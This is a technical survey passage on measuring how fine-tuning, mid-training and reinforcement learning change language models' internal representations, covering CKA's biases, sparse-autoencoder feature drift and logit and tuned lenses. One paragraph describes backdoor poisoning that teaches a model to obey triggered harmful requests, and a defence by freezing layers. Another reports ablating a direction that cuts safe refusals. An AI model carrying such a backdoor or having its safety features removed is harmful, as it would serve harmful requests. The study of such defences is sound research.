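*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) uses CKA because independently trained models do not match neuron by neuron. A fine-tuned model's neurons mostly do match its base model's, so a reversed sign in one entry of a hidden state is a real difference, but CKA does not detect it. *LastOPD* (2026) gives some evidence that the entries keep their roles. It ranks hidden-state entries by average activation and reports that two models of the same lineage share 93 per cent of the top 1 per cent.

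Measures that depend on coordinates, such as L2 distance, can overstate how much two models differ. If long fine-tuning rotated the hidden states and later layers undid the rotation, the L2 distance could be large with no effect on the output.

Both kinds of measure are therefore worth using. If the L2 distance is large and CKA is close to 1, fine-tuning has probably shifted, rescaled or rotated the dominant structure as a whole. The mean shift then helps to distinguish a shift from a rescaling or a rotation.

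### Whether the scores follow behaviour

Ding and colleagues tested the measures against models' observable behavior, arguing that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a model can do and stay steady under other changes.

They took hidden states from BERT, an early transformer, and removed the directions with the least variance a few at a time. They then trained a probe to classify sentence sentiment from what remained. To decide when a measure had detected the removal, they compared its value with the typical difference between two BERT models pretrained from different random seeds. The results below are for the last layer, where the probe had 80 per cent accuracy before any directions were removed and guessing would give 50.

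| Measure | Directions removed before the measure passed the threshold (%) | Probe accuracy by then (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55 | 75 |
| Procrustes distance | about 85 | 70 |
| CKA | 97 | 63 |

CKA stayed within the range that a new random seed would produce, though not necessarily at 1, until 97 per cent of the directions were gone. A base model and its fine-tuned version are usually much more similar than two separately pretrained models, so comparing them would require a stricter threshold.

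PWCCA looks best in this test but failed another, where it gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA distinguished the layers well, and Procrustes distance did so when they were at least four or five layers apart.

The same researchers also compared 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, each fine-tuned on the same task with a different seed. This test is closer to comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, because all the models started from the same weights. The copies performed similarly on familiar data, but their accuracy on an unfamiliar test ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. Differences in their hidden states partly predicted these differences in accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA. On two harder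 tests, no measure had a correlation above 0.25.

A later survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), also reports that no measure consistently outperformed the others in tests of this kind.

*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) shows that CKA can also fall without any loss of function. It proves that moving a subset of the inputs' states far enough in one direction can lower CKA to a small limit, even if a later layer ignores that direction. In the four-input example, moving a single state very far in one model lowers CKA to about 0.34. With tens of thousands of inputs, a single outlier can bring CKA close to zero, although it has to move further.

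They then trained an image classifier to produce whatever CKA scores they chose while keeping its outputs the same. The original network was 85.9 per cent accurate. Two manipulated versions were each 85.4 per cent accurate, one trained to make its first and last layers as similar as possible and the other to make all its layers as different as possible. They also shaped the grid of layer-by-layer scores into a picture of a Christmas tree. In one manipulated network, they found that training had moved part of a single image class away from everything else, much as their theorem would suggest.

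These networks were built specifically to produce misleading CKA values, unlike ordinary fine-tuned models. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that the problematic changes may never arise in many applications, and they recommend using several measures together. But fine-tuning could plausibly move the activations for one group of inputs, such as harmful requests, far from the rest. A low CKA would then reflect that group alone, and the model might process all other inputs as before.

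High CKA scores can be just as uninformative about behaviour. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared instruction-tuned models from eight families on reasoning problems. Pairs of models had an average CKA of 0.951 on problems they answered differently and 0.906 on problems they answered the same way. The two sets of problems varied in size, which can affect CKA, so the direction of the gap may not mean much. Still, two models can score above 0.9 and give different answers. Pairs of models with random weights scored 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained pairs.

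CKA values also have no natural unit, so a CKA of 0.9 does not mean that two layers are 90 per cent the same. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that these values carry no intuitive meaning, unlike scores from measures that run one network's layers inside another.

### Small samples push CKA towards 1

Each diagonal entry in a similarity table is an input's similarity to itself, which is never negative, so two tables overlap along the diagonal even if the models have nothing in common. The diagonal has little effect when there are many inputs and the states vary in few directions, but it can dominate the comparison when the states have more dimensions than there are inputs.

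Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the score of two unrelated random matrices. When both have $d$ columns and $n$ rows, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{unrelated}} \approx \frac{d}{d + n + 1}$$

*On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained and fine-tuned models using 100 sentences and states with 768 entries. Random matrices of that shape would score about 0.88. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses 1,000 inputs, and the OLMo 2 7B states have 4,096 entries, so the formula gives a random score of 0.80. With 100,000 inputs, that score would fall to 0.04.

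These are worst cases, because the formula assumes that the states vary equally in every direction. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the chance level grows with effective dimension, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the variation. If the states varied in only ten directions, 1,000 inputs would give a chance level of about 0.01.

Effective dimension can also change from layer to layer, which can distort a plot of CKA across layers. Suppose the true similarity between two models is 0.90 at two layers, but the effective dimension is 500 at one and 20 at the other. With 1,000 inputs, uncorrected CKA would be about 0.93 at the layer with the higher dimension and 0.90 at the other. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that effective dimension falls sharply in roughly the last fifth of the layers in both base and fine-tuned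 models. Part of a drop in uncorrected CKA in those layers could therefore come from the measure itself.

The standard correction, debiased CKA, removes the diagonal and adjusts for the centring. Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with human brain recordings, then shuffled the recordings so they no longer matched the images. Ordinary CKA stayed high after the shuffle, while debiased CKA fell to zero.

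Debiased CKA comes out too low when researchers record only some of the neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show this in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* and offer a further correction. For two perfectly aligned representations with 300 effective dimensions, sampling 200 neurons from each would give a score of about 0.40. The problem is common in neuroscience but rarely arises with language models, because researchers can record every entry of the hidden state.

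A more general remedy is to measure the chance level directly. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the inputs of one model so that the rows no longer correspond, recompute the score, and repeat this 200 times. They take a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the original score $s$:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

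With a threshold of 0.80, for example, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.75. Nearest-neighbour overlap needs less correction because its chance level is only $k/(n-1)$ and does not depend on the size of the hidden state.

Gröger and colleagues used this method to test the claim that text and image models grow more alike as they become more capable. The correction lowered the correlation between capability and CKA from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

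Shi and colleagues dispute part of this result. The original analysis used the highest score across all pairs of layers, and they argue that correcting this maximum can distort the trend. In the LLaMA-1 models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, CKA's trend with language model size kept its sign after correction. Comparisons of base and fine-tuned models can avoid this dispute by pairing each layer with the same-numbered layer in the other model instead of searching for the best match.

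### Tokens, templates and very large activations

CKA needs one row per input, but a prompt has a hidden state for every token. Researchers use the last token's state, average the states of all the tokens, or give each token its own row.

The last token is the natural choice for studying the next prediction. However, if every prompt ends with the same words, the early layers may have little variation to compare at that token. This is probably why Usama and Chang, who used the last token, report a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer.

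Averaging the states of a prompt's tokens includes the first token, whose state is often very large in chat-style models and other models that read text left to right. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this token pushed the cosine similarity of almost any two words, including random pairs, to about 1.000. The researchers solved the problem by leaving the first token out. Centring would remove the token's contribution if it were the same for every prompt, but averaging divides it by the prompt's length, so it is larger for short prompts. CKA on averaged states could therefore partly reflect prompt length.

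The choice of measure and pooling can reverse the result of a comparison. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) compared how a code model represents the same 164 problems in different programming languages. Python looked unusually similar to the other languages by cosine similarity and unusually different by CKA. The cosine figures used states averaged over tokens and the CKA figures used every token, so the disagreement could come from the measure, the pooling, or both.

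Chat templates are the markers that developers put around each turn of a conversation. A fine-tuned chat model normally receives them, while a base model may have seen few or none. If each model gets its usual format, part of the measured difference between their activations comes from the inputs. Giving both models plain text fixes that but takes the chat model outside its normal use, and giving both the template gives the base model unfamiliar text. None of the three options is neutral, so it is best to run at least two and check whether the layer-by-layer similarity curve keeps its shape.

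A few entries of the hidden state can also dominate the score, as the first feature did in the four-input example. In the five models that *LastOPD* examines, the largest entry is 32 to 83 times the median. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Where activations are very large, one or two directions can account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance. CKA at such a layer mostly compares one or two numbers per input, so a high score is weak evidence that the other directions match. This also makes it risky to compare a Qwen curve with an OLMo curve.

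Cosine similarity has the same weakness. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five entries determined most of its variation in the later layers of several early transformers. A simple check, suggested in *LastOPD*, is to recompute CKA after removing the top 1 per cent of entries from each model.

### A checklist for reading a layerwise CKA curve

1. Find out which tokens the researchers used, whether they left out the first one, and whether both models received exactly the same text, including any chat template.
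2. Compare the number of inputs with the size of the hidden state. If the inputs are not far more numerous, look for debiased CKA.
3. Look for a noise baseline at every layer, made by shuffling one model's inputs. If the rows are tokens, whole prompts should move together, because tokens from one prompt are not independent.
4. Look for a second baseline that shows how much difference is ordinary. Shuffling only tests whether two models are related at all, and a base model and its fine-tuned version plainly are. Two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed make a better yardstick. A dip no larger than the difference between those runs may have nothing to do with what the training taught.
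5. Check whether the curve survives the removal of the largest entries and of any outlying inputs.
6. Look for a measure that depends on coordinates, such as L2 distance relative to the length of the states. Without one, a reversed feature or a constant shift could leave the curve flat at 1.
7. Read the vertical axis. A plunge on a scale from 0.9 to 1 may be a small change, and a small change in CKA may hide the loss of a feature that matters.
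8. Check whether the last point comes before or after the final normalisation, which can change which entries dominate and so create a jump at the very end.

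## Which layers' activations change, and at which stage of training

Researchers first used CKA to study fine-tuning in BERT and related models, which are small by current standards. In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) fine-tuned separate copies of RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA for each of twelve language-understanding tasks. In RoBERTa and ALBERT, the early layers stayed similar to those of the pretrained model, but the later layers did not resemble any of its layers.

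The later layers also resembled one another, which suggested that some of them contributed little. When the researchers removed the top four layers of a RoBERTa model that classified Yelp reviews, its score fell only from 96.1 to 95.5. ELECTRA's late layers differed more from one another, and its performance dropped quickly when they removed even one or two.

Neerudu and colleagues also found the largest changes in the later layers when they fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and T5 on similar tasks. Fewer layers changed in GPT-2 than in BERT, and in T5 the last layer was sometimes more similar to the pretrained model than the layer before it.

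These results may not apply to chat models. Fine-tuning a classifier means using the last hidden state to choose between a few labels, whereas the pretrained model used it to predict words. A chat model still predicts the next token, so its top layers may not need to change as much.

### Supervised fine-tuning changes the last layers' activations most

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares base and SFT checkpoints of more recent models, namely Mistral-7B and OLMo 2 with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers took 1,000 inputs from each of seven datasets, including tests of general knowledge, mathematics and code, and averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each input.

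In OLMo 2 32B, CKA between the two checkpoints stays above 0.98 up to layer 56 and falls to about 0.94 at the last layer. The mean shift is below 1 for most of the network and exceeds 12 in the final five layers. However, the paper gives the total for the mean-shift result as 40 layers, and OLMo 2 32B has 64. OLMo 2 13B has 40, so the mean-shift figures may belong to that model.

Both measures show divergence in the later layers, but the drop in CKA is small and the jump in mean shift is hard to interpret. The effective ranks reported for the 13B model suggest that distortion from a falling effective dimension explains at most about 0.01 of the 0.04 drop. The mean shift is an absolute distance, and hidden states grow much larger near the output in both models, so the jump from 1 to 12 overstates the relative change.

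The paper's appendix lists OLMo 2 Instruct as trained with SFT alone, but that model also went through DPO and RLVR. Any curve that used it would include the effects of those stages.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a separate dataset and measured the change in each layer's attention weights. In the 13B model, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers, climbed steadily after the midpoint and passed 0.10 at the last layer. Layers with larger weight changes also had lower cosine similarity between the two models' activations, with a correlation of −0.79. Any two quantities that change steadily with depth will correlate, so this does not show that one caused the other.

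### The middle layers can still matter more

The same study tested which layers affect performance by replacing blocks of the base model's layers with their SFT counterparts, and vice versa. In one test on OLMo 2 13B, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions by 0.001, swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. These swaps barely mattered, since a difference of 0.003 is three answers in 1,000.

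Training only selected layers had larger effects. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. They divided each model into five equal blocks of layers and varied which blocks held most of the trainable parameters, keeping the total roughly the same. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with blocks numbered from the input.

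| Model | LoRA in all layers | LoRA in the best blocks | Best blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.28 | 0.375 | 2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.27 | 0.30 | 2 to 4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 2 and 3 |

The paper describes the best-performing block in the 7B model as upper-middle, but its notation places that block between 20 and 40 per cent of the way from input to output. Training only the first block gave 0.22 in the 13B model and 0.25 in the 32B model. Training only the last block of the 1B model gave 0.135, compared with 0.19 when all layers were trained.

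Choosing the best of several configurations after seeing the scores exaggerates its advantage over the baseline. But the first and last layers again gave poor results when the researchers split the 13B model into ten smaller blocks and tested it on recognising toxic text. Accuracy was 0.450 for the first block, 0.477 for the fifth and 0.382 for the last.

Activations change most in the late layers, even though training the middle layers works best. These findings are compatible because later layers can amplify a difference that a middle layer adds to the residual stream. The hidden state also becomes a usable prediction in the late layers. In OLMo 2 32B, next-token predictions taken directly from the hidden states were right less than 5 per cent of the time through the first 50 layers, but reached 60 per cent accuracy on one dataset within the last 14.

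A drop in CKA in the late layers could therefore come from weight changes in the middle layers. Measuring CKA in a model with LoRA training only in its middle layers would test this directly. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch. Representations changed most in about the last tenth of the layers, but those layers were not necessarily the most important for the task.

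### Predicting the important layers in advance

In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the important layers before any fine-tuning. They used CKA to compare each layer with its neighbours in the same model. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the hidden states changed most from one layer to the next between layers 8 and 14, and very little after layer 15. The pattern was similar on five datasets.

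The researchers then fine-tuned five models on each dataset. To see which changes mattered, they put small groups of the original layers back into the fine-tuned model and measured how much its test loss rose. The rise was usually largest around the layers that had differed most from their neighbours before fine-tuning. The rank correlation between a layer's similarity to its neighbours and the resulting loss ranged from −0.51 to −0.97.

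All five of those models had already been instruction-trained. For the Llama 2 7B base model, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, so the method has not been shown to work on a base model. It may depend on structure that instruction training creates or strengthens.

The researchers also used the prediction to defend against backdoor attacks, in which poisoned training examples teach a model to obey harmful requests that contain a trigger phrase. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the attack succeeded 35.0 per cent of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing the five layers least similar to their neighbours cut this to 9.0 per cent, while freezing the five most similar layers cut it to 17.7 per cent. The most similar layers in this model are mainly in the second half, so simply freezing the lower-middle layers might have worked just as well.

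### Whether the two models still use the same features

Sparse autoencoders allow a more detailed comparison than CKA. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. If an autoencoder trained on the base model also reconstructs the chat model's hidden states well, the same dictionary describes both models.

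In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained autoencoders at about 35, 55 and 75 per cent of each base model's depth, each with 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active at a time. Switching from pretraining text to chat text increased the unexplained share of the variance by about 5 per cent, more than the further 2 to 3 per cent added by switching from the base model to the chat model.

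The Qwen2.5 autoencoders lost almost nothing in either move, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data.

The hidden states changed even though the dictionary reconstructed them well. On identical pretraining text, the cosine similarity between the two models' states was below 0.9 for 13.0 per cent of tokens at the early depth, 17.1 per cent at the middle depth and 12.7 per cent at the late depth. These are medians across the models. For those tokens, only 10 to 50 per cent of the features active in either model were active in both. The researchers call this feature drift, meaning that the dictionary still works but fine-tuning changes when its features become active. The overlap is presumably higher across all tokens, since this sample contains only those that differed most.

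Unlike the differences in OLMo 2, these do not grow steadily towards the output. However, the deepest measurement is at 75 per cent of the model's depth, and CKA in OLMo 2 32B starts to fall only at about 88 per cent, so the measurements could have missed a similar late change. The results suggest that many individual tokens' activations can change in layers where an average over whole prompts might look stable.

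Some of these changes affect behaviour. For the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B separately, the researchers picked the 64 middle-layer features that responded most strongly to harmful instructions relative to harmless ones. Only five features appeared in both lists. They then used each list to build a direction in the hidden state and removed it from the chat model. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 1.0 to about 0.1 with the chat model's features, but only to about 0.7 with the base model's. Some of the difference between the lists could come from the prompts, because the chat model received its usual template and the base model a plainer format.

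### Mid-training reshapes the network, but not in one pattern

Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied mid-training and reinforcement learning separately. They mid-trained open base models on about 27 billion tokens, emphasizing mathematics, code and science, then trained them with reinforcement learning. They compared the weights of two 8-billion-parameter models: Granite-3.3, an ordinary transformer, and Nemotron-H, which replaces most attention layers with Mamba layers. A Mamba layer keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token.

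| Model | Training | Relative weight change | Weights that moved by less than 1% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | Mid-training | 0.175 | 9.3 |
| Granite-3.3 | Reinforcement learning after mid-training | 0.0003 | 95.9 |
| Granite-3.3 | Reinforcement learning from the base model | 0.0004 | 96.0 |
| Nemotron-H | Mid-training | 0.112 | 2.7 |
| Nemotron-H | Reinforcement learning after mid-training | 0.0003 | 93.5 |
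| Nemotron-H | Reinforcement learning from the base model | 0.0002 | 94.2 |

Mid-training moved the weights about 580 times as far as reinforcement learning in Granite-3.3 and 370 times as far in Nemotron-H. The 1 per cent tolerance does not count changes of a single bfloat16 step, but the researchers report that the contrast between the stages holds for tolerances from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

The size of the weight change again predicted its effect poorly. Reinforcement learning changed Granite-3.3's weights by about the same amount whether it started from the base model or the mid-trained one, but the base model still scored near zero on hard competition mathematics afterward. Adding science data to mid-training also barely altered the size of the change, which was 0.175 with the data and 0.177 without it. The two updates differed substantially in direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.52.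 After the same reinforcement learning, the model with science data scored 52.9 on graduate-level science questions, compared with 35.5 for the model without it.

For the activations, the researchers added Llama 3.1 8B and ran 200 prompts each from Wikipedia, the web corpus C4, and GSM8K through every checkpoint. They averaged the hidden states over tokens. The table shows some of the largest differences between the base and mid-trained models.

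| Model | Prompts | Lowest CKA | Layer | CKA at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | GSM8K | 0.63 | 40 of 40 | 0.63 |
| Granite-3.3 | Wikipedia and C4 | 0.89 | 40 of 40 | 0.89 |
| Nemotron-H | GSM8K | 0.41 | 48 of 52 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | C4 | 0.71 | 29 of 32 | 0.90 |

In all three models, similarity to the base model is lowest in roughly the last tenth of the network. Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H changed more on mathematics than on Wikipedia, while Llama 3.1 changed most on web text. Granite-3.3 is least similar at its last layer, but the other two become more similar to their base models again before the output. Their last layers might have removed some of the difference, or they might have added a larger component that both versions share. CKA cannot distinguish between these explanations.

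### Reinforcement learning barely changes CKA

Runwal and colleagues also compared each mid-trained model with the same model after reinforcement learning. The lowest CKA at any layer was 0.9993, for Nemotron-H on GSM8K. For the other two models, CKA was at least 0.9996 at every layer on all three sets of prompts.

With only 200 prompts and 4,096 entries per hidden state, even unrelated random matrices would have a CKA of about 0.95. But CKA was as low as 0.41 between a base and a mid-trained model on the same prompts, so it could detect large changes here. Reinforcement learning evidently caused no large changes on these prompts.

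Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT and reinforcement learning more fairly, by training models with each method from the same base model to similar accuracy on a new task. The models trained with reinforcement learning kept a similarity of 0.94 to the base model, as measured by CKNNA, the near-neighbour variant of CKA, while the SFT models moved considerably further away.

Two runs of the same training recipe also produce different activations. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) measured this variation in Qwen3-1.7B. Chen, Le and colleagues used sparse autoencoders at layers 14 and 22 to find pairs of features, one from each layer, that were active together on 500 prompts. They kept the 10,000 strongest pairs for each model. The distance between two models was the number of pairs found in only one, divided by the number found in at least one.

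| Training | Distance between two runs | Distance from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 |
| GRPO, 100 to 300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 |

SFT changed the models well beyond the ordinary variation between runs. DPO's effect was borderline, and GRPO's changes were indistinguishable from that variation even though the model improved at its task. GRPO may still have had an effect, since every run could share a change too small to stand out. The training was also very light. Qwen3-1.7B, like Qwen3-14B, is the name of a post-trained model, so the starting point may not have been a true base model.

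Chen and colleagues found the same order in Tülu 3, which had much heavier training. The overlap in feature pairs was 0.669 between the base and SFT models, 0.796 between SFT and DPO, and 0.906 or 0.958 between DPO and RLVR, depending on the algorithm. The two RLVR models had an overlap of 0.903, so each was at least as close to its DPO parent as to the other.

As in OLMo 2 7B, SFT's larger effect in Tülu 3 could be partly due to its being the first stage. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* also reports that, in OLMo 2 7B, a probe's accuracy at reading information from the prompt rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT, then levelled off. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that many features specific to an SFT model appear early in its training and persist.

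*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), unlike SFT and DPO, steadily lowered the effective dimension of the hidden states in Tülu 3.1.

### What a CKA of 0.998 leaves open

Reinforcement learning greatly improved two of the three models in *PRISM* at competition mathematics, despite the high CKA. On 200 problems, the share of correct answers rose from 43.1 to 64.6 per cent in Llama 3.1 and from 61.6 to 83.0 per cent in Nemotron-H, but only from 75.5 to 79.5 per cent in Granite-3.3. Llama 3.1 also assigned higher probabilities to the tokens it chose, with the typical value rising from about 0.69 to 0.77.

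A simple case shows how much a score of 0.998 can hide. Suppose a layer has one dominant feature and an unrelated weaker one with a fraction $r$ of its strength. If fine-tuning erases the weaker feature,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^4}}$$

In the earlier example, the erased feature was a tenth as strong as the dominant one ($r = 0.1$), and CKA was still 0.99995. CKA would fall only to 0.998 if a feature about a quarter as strong as the dominant one ($r \approx 0.25$) disappeared completely, or if forty unrelated features, each a tenth as strong, disappeared together. Uncertainty about an answer could plausibly be a feature of this size.

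The choice of text matters too. Runwal and colleagues measured CKA on fixed texts, but the models solved the problems by writing answers typically more than 1,000 tokens long. Small differences in each token's probabilities can add up over that length and lead to different solutions.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) shows that the measured similarity between a base model and its instruction-tuned version can depend on whether they process their own text. It groups tokens by each of eight properties, such as how unpredictable the incoming token was, and compares the groups' average hidden states in the two models. On text that the tuned model had not written, the averages pointed in similar directions for seven of the eight properties. When each model processed its own output, the cosine similarity was negative for all eight, but CKA was at least 0.79 for six.

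CKA between hidden states also does not measure changes to the readout. For example, reinforcement learning could make a model more confident by rescaling only the final normalisation, and CKA would stay at exactly 1 at every layer before it.

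## Comparing the two models' predictions layer by layer

Researchers can also decode hidden states to see which tokens each model would favour if it stopped at a given layer. Comparing these predictions emphasises the differences that affect the next token. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surrogate Fidelity* that, with two candidate tokens, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities is the dot product of the normalised final hidden state and the difference between the tokens' columns in the unembedding matrix. A small change in that state along the difference vector can alter the prediction a lot, while even a change large enough to lower CKA considerably leaves the ratio unchanged if it is at right angles to that vector.

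### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies a model's readout to an intermediate hidden state:

$$p^{l} = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\mathrm{Norm}(h^{l})\,W_U\bigr)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $p^{l}$ is the prediction decoded at layer $l$. The prediction at the last layer, $p^{L}$, is the model's actual output. The last hidden state equals $h^{l}$ plus everything the later layers add, so using the logit lens at layer $l$ amounts to assuming they add nothing.

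That assumption often fails. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, compared each token's average probability over many texts under the logit lens with its average in the model's output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two sets of averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By comparison, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits, despite the models' very different sizes. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often just the most recent input token.

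The tuned lens corrects the hidden state before decoding it. Each layer has its own matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$:

$$\tilde p^{\,l} = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h^{l} + b_l)\,W_U\bigr)$$

The vector $b_l$ approximates what the later layers add on average. The matrix $A_l$ maps the directions that layer $l$ uses to those that the readout uses. Training the lens means freezing the model, running text through it and adjusting $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the average of $\mathrm{KL}(p^{L}\,\|\,\tilde p^{\,l})$. Belrose and colleagues started with $A_l$ as the identity matrix, which makes the tuned lens initially equivalent to the logit lens. They then trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total.

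Training fits the tuned lens to the model's own final prediction, not to the token that actually came next, so it does not reward the lens for predicting the text better than the model does. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens in every model tested. But because its target is the final prediction, the tuned lens measures how much of that prediction a simple map can recover from layer $l$, which can be more than the model has computed by that layer.

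### Distance to the final output and distance between the models

KL divergence is the usual measure of how far apart two predictions are. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The natural logarithm gives a result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose the fine-tuned model's prediction for three tokens is $F = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and the base model's is $B = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. Then

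$$\mathrm{KL}(F\|B) = 0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.236 - 0.081 - 0.069 \approx 0.085$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(B\|F) = 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.2} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.1} \approx -0.168 + 0.122 + 0.139 \approx 0.092$$

The direction hardly matters here, but it matters a lot when one model assigns almost no probability to a token that is likely under the other. If the fine-tuned model splits its probability equally between two tokens and the base model gives them 0.999 and 0.001, the divergence is 2.76 nats in one direction and 0.69 in the other.

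*Sparse but Critical* uses Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from their midpoint and so doesn't require choosing a direction. The JS divergence between $F$ and $B$ is about 0.022 nats. JS divergence can never exceed 0.69 nats, so a few extreme tokens can't dominate an average.

Researchers use KL divergence across depth to measure two quantities that are easy to confuse:

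$$C^{l} = \mathrm{KL}(p^{l}\,\|\,p^{L}) \qquad\qquad D^{l} = \mathrm{KL}(p^{l}_{F}\,\|\,p^{l}_{B})$$

$C^{l}$ is the distance between a model's prediction at layer $l$ and the same model's final output. Each model's curve across layers shows how late its prediction settles. $D^{l}$ is the distance between the fine-tuned and base models' predictions at layer $l$, and it shows where they diverge.

Suppose both models decode to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) at layer 20. This is also the base model's final output, but the fine-tuned model's final output is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). $C$ is then 0 for the base model and 0.092 for the fine-tuned one, even though the models agree at layer 20 and $D$ is 0. A gap between two convergence curves therefore does not show that the models differ at that depth. If each model instead decoded to its own final output at layer 20, the curves would meet there because both values of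 $C$ would be 0, but the models would differ, with a $D$ of 0.085.

### Whose readout and whose lens

To compute $D^{l}$, one can decode each model with its own readout or use the same readout for both. Suppose fine-tuning changed only the weights of the final normalisation. With each model's own readout, the decoded predictions would differ from the first layer onwards, so a change at the very end of the model would look spread across its layers. With a shared readout, the predictions would agree at every layer, and the change would be invisible. It is best to plot both curves, since any difference between them comes from the readout. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) does something similar in a study of layer swaps, using the fine-tuned model's readout for the main results and the base model's as a check.

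Tuned lenses make this choice harder, because training a separate lens for each model can create a difference where the hidden states have none. Suppose the two models are identical up to layer 30, and the last two layers of the fine-tuned model raise the probability of its preferred token from 0.67 to 0.87. The base model's layer 10 lens trains towards 0.67, while the fine-tuned model's trains towards 0.87. The normalisation cancels any uniform scaling, but a lens can have a similar effect to scaling up the logits by shrinking directions irrelevant to the prediction. The two models would then appear to differ at layer 10, even though their hidden states there are identical.

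Separate lenses can also hide a difference. If fine-tuning halves the strength of a feature in the middle layers and a later layer doubles it again, a lens trained on the fine-tuned model can learn the same doubling. Its decoded predictions would then match the base model's even though the hidden states differ.

Using the same lens and readout for both models avoids the first problem, because identical hidden states always give identical predictions. However, a shared lens may decode the fine-tuned model's hidden states inaccurately if they have moved away from the ones the lens was trained on.

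In 2023, Belrose and colleagues measured how well a lens trained on a base model works on a fine-tuned one, using LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. They applied LLaMA's lens to Vicuna, keeping Vicuna's own unembedding matrix, and compared it with a lens trained on Vicuna. On web and other pretraining-style text, the predictions from LLaMA's lens were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than those from Vicuna's lens. On conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had barely affected the representations that the lens uses.

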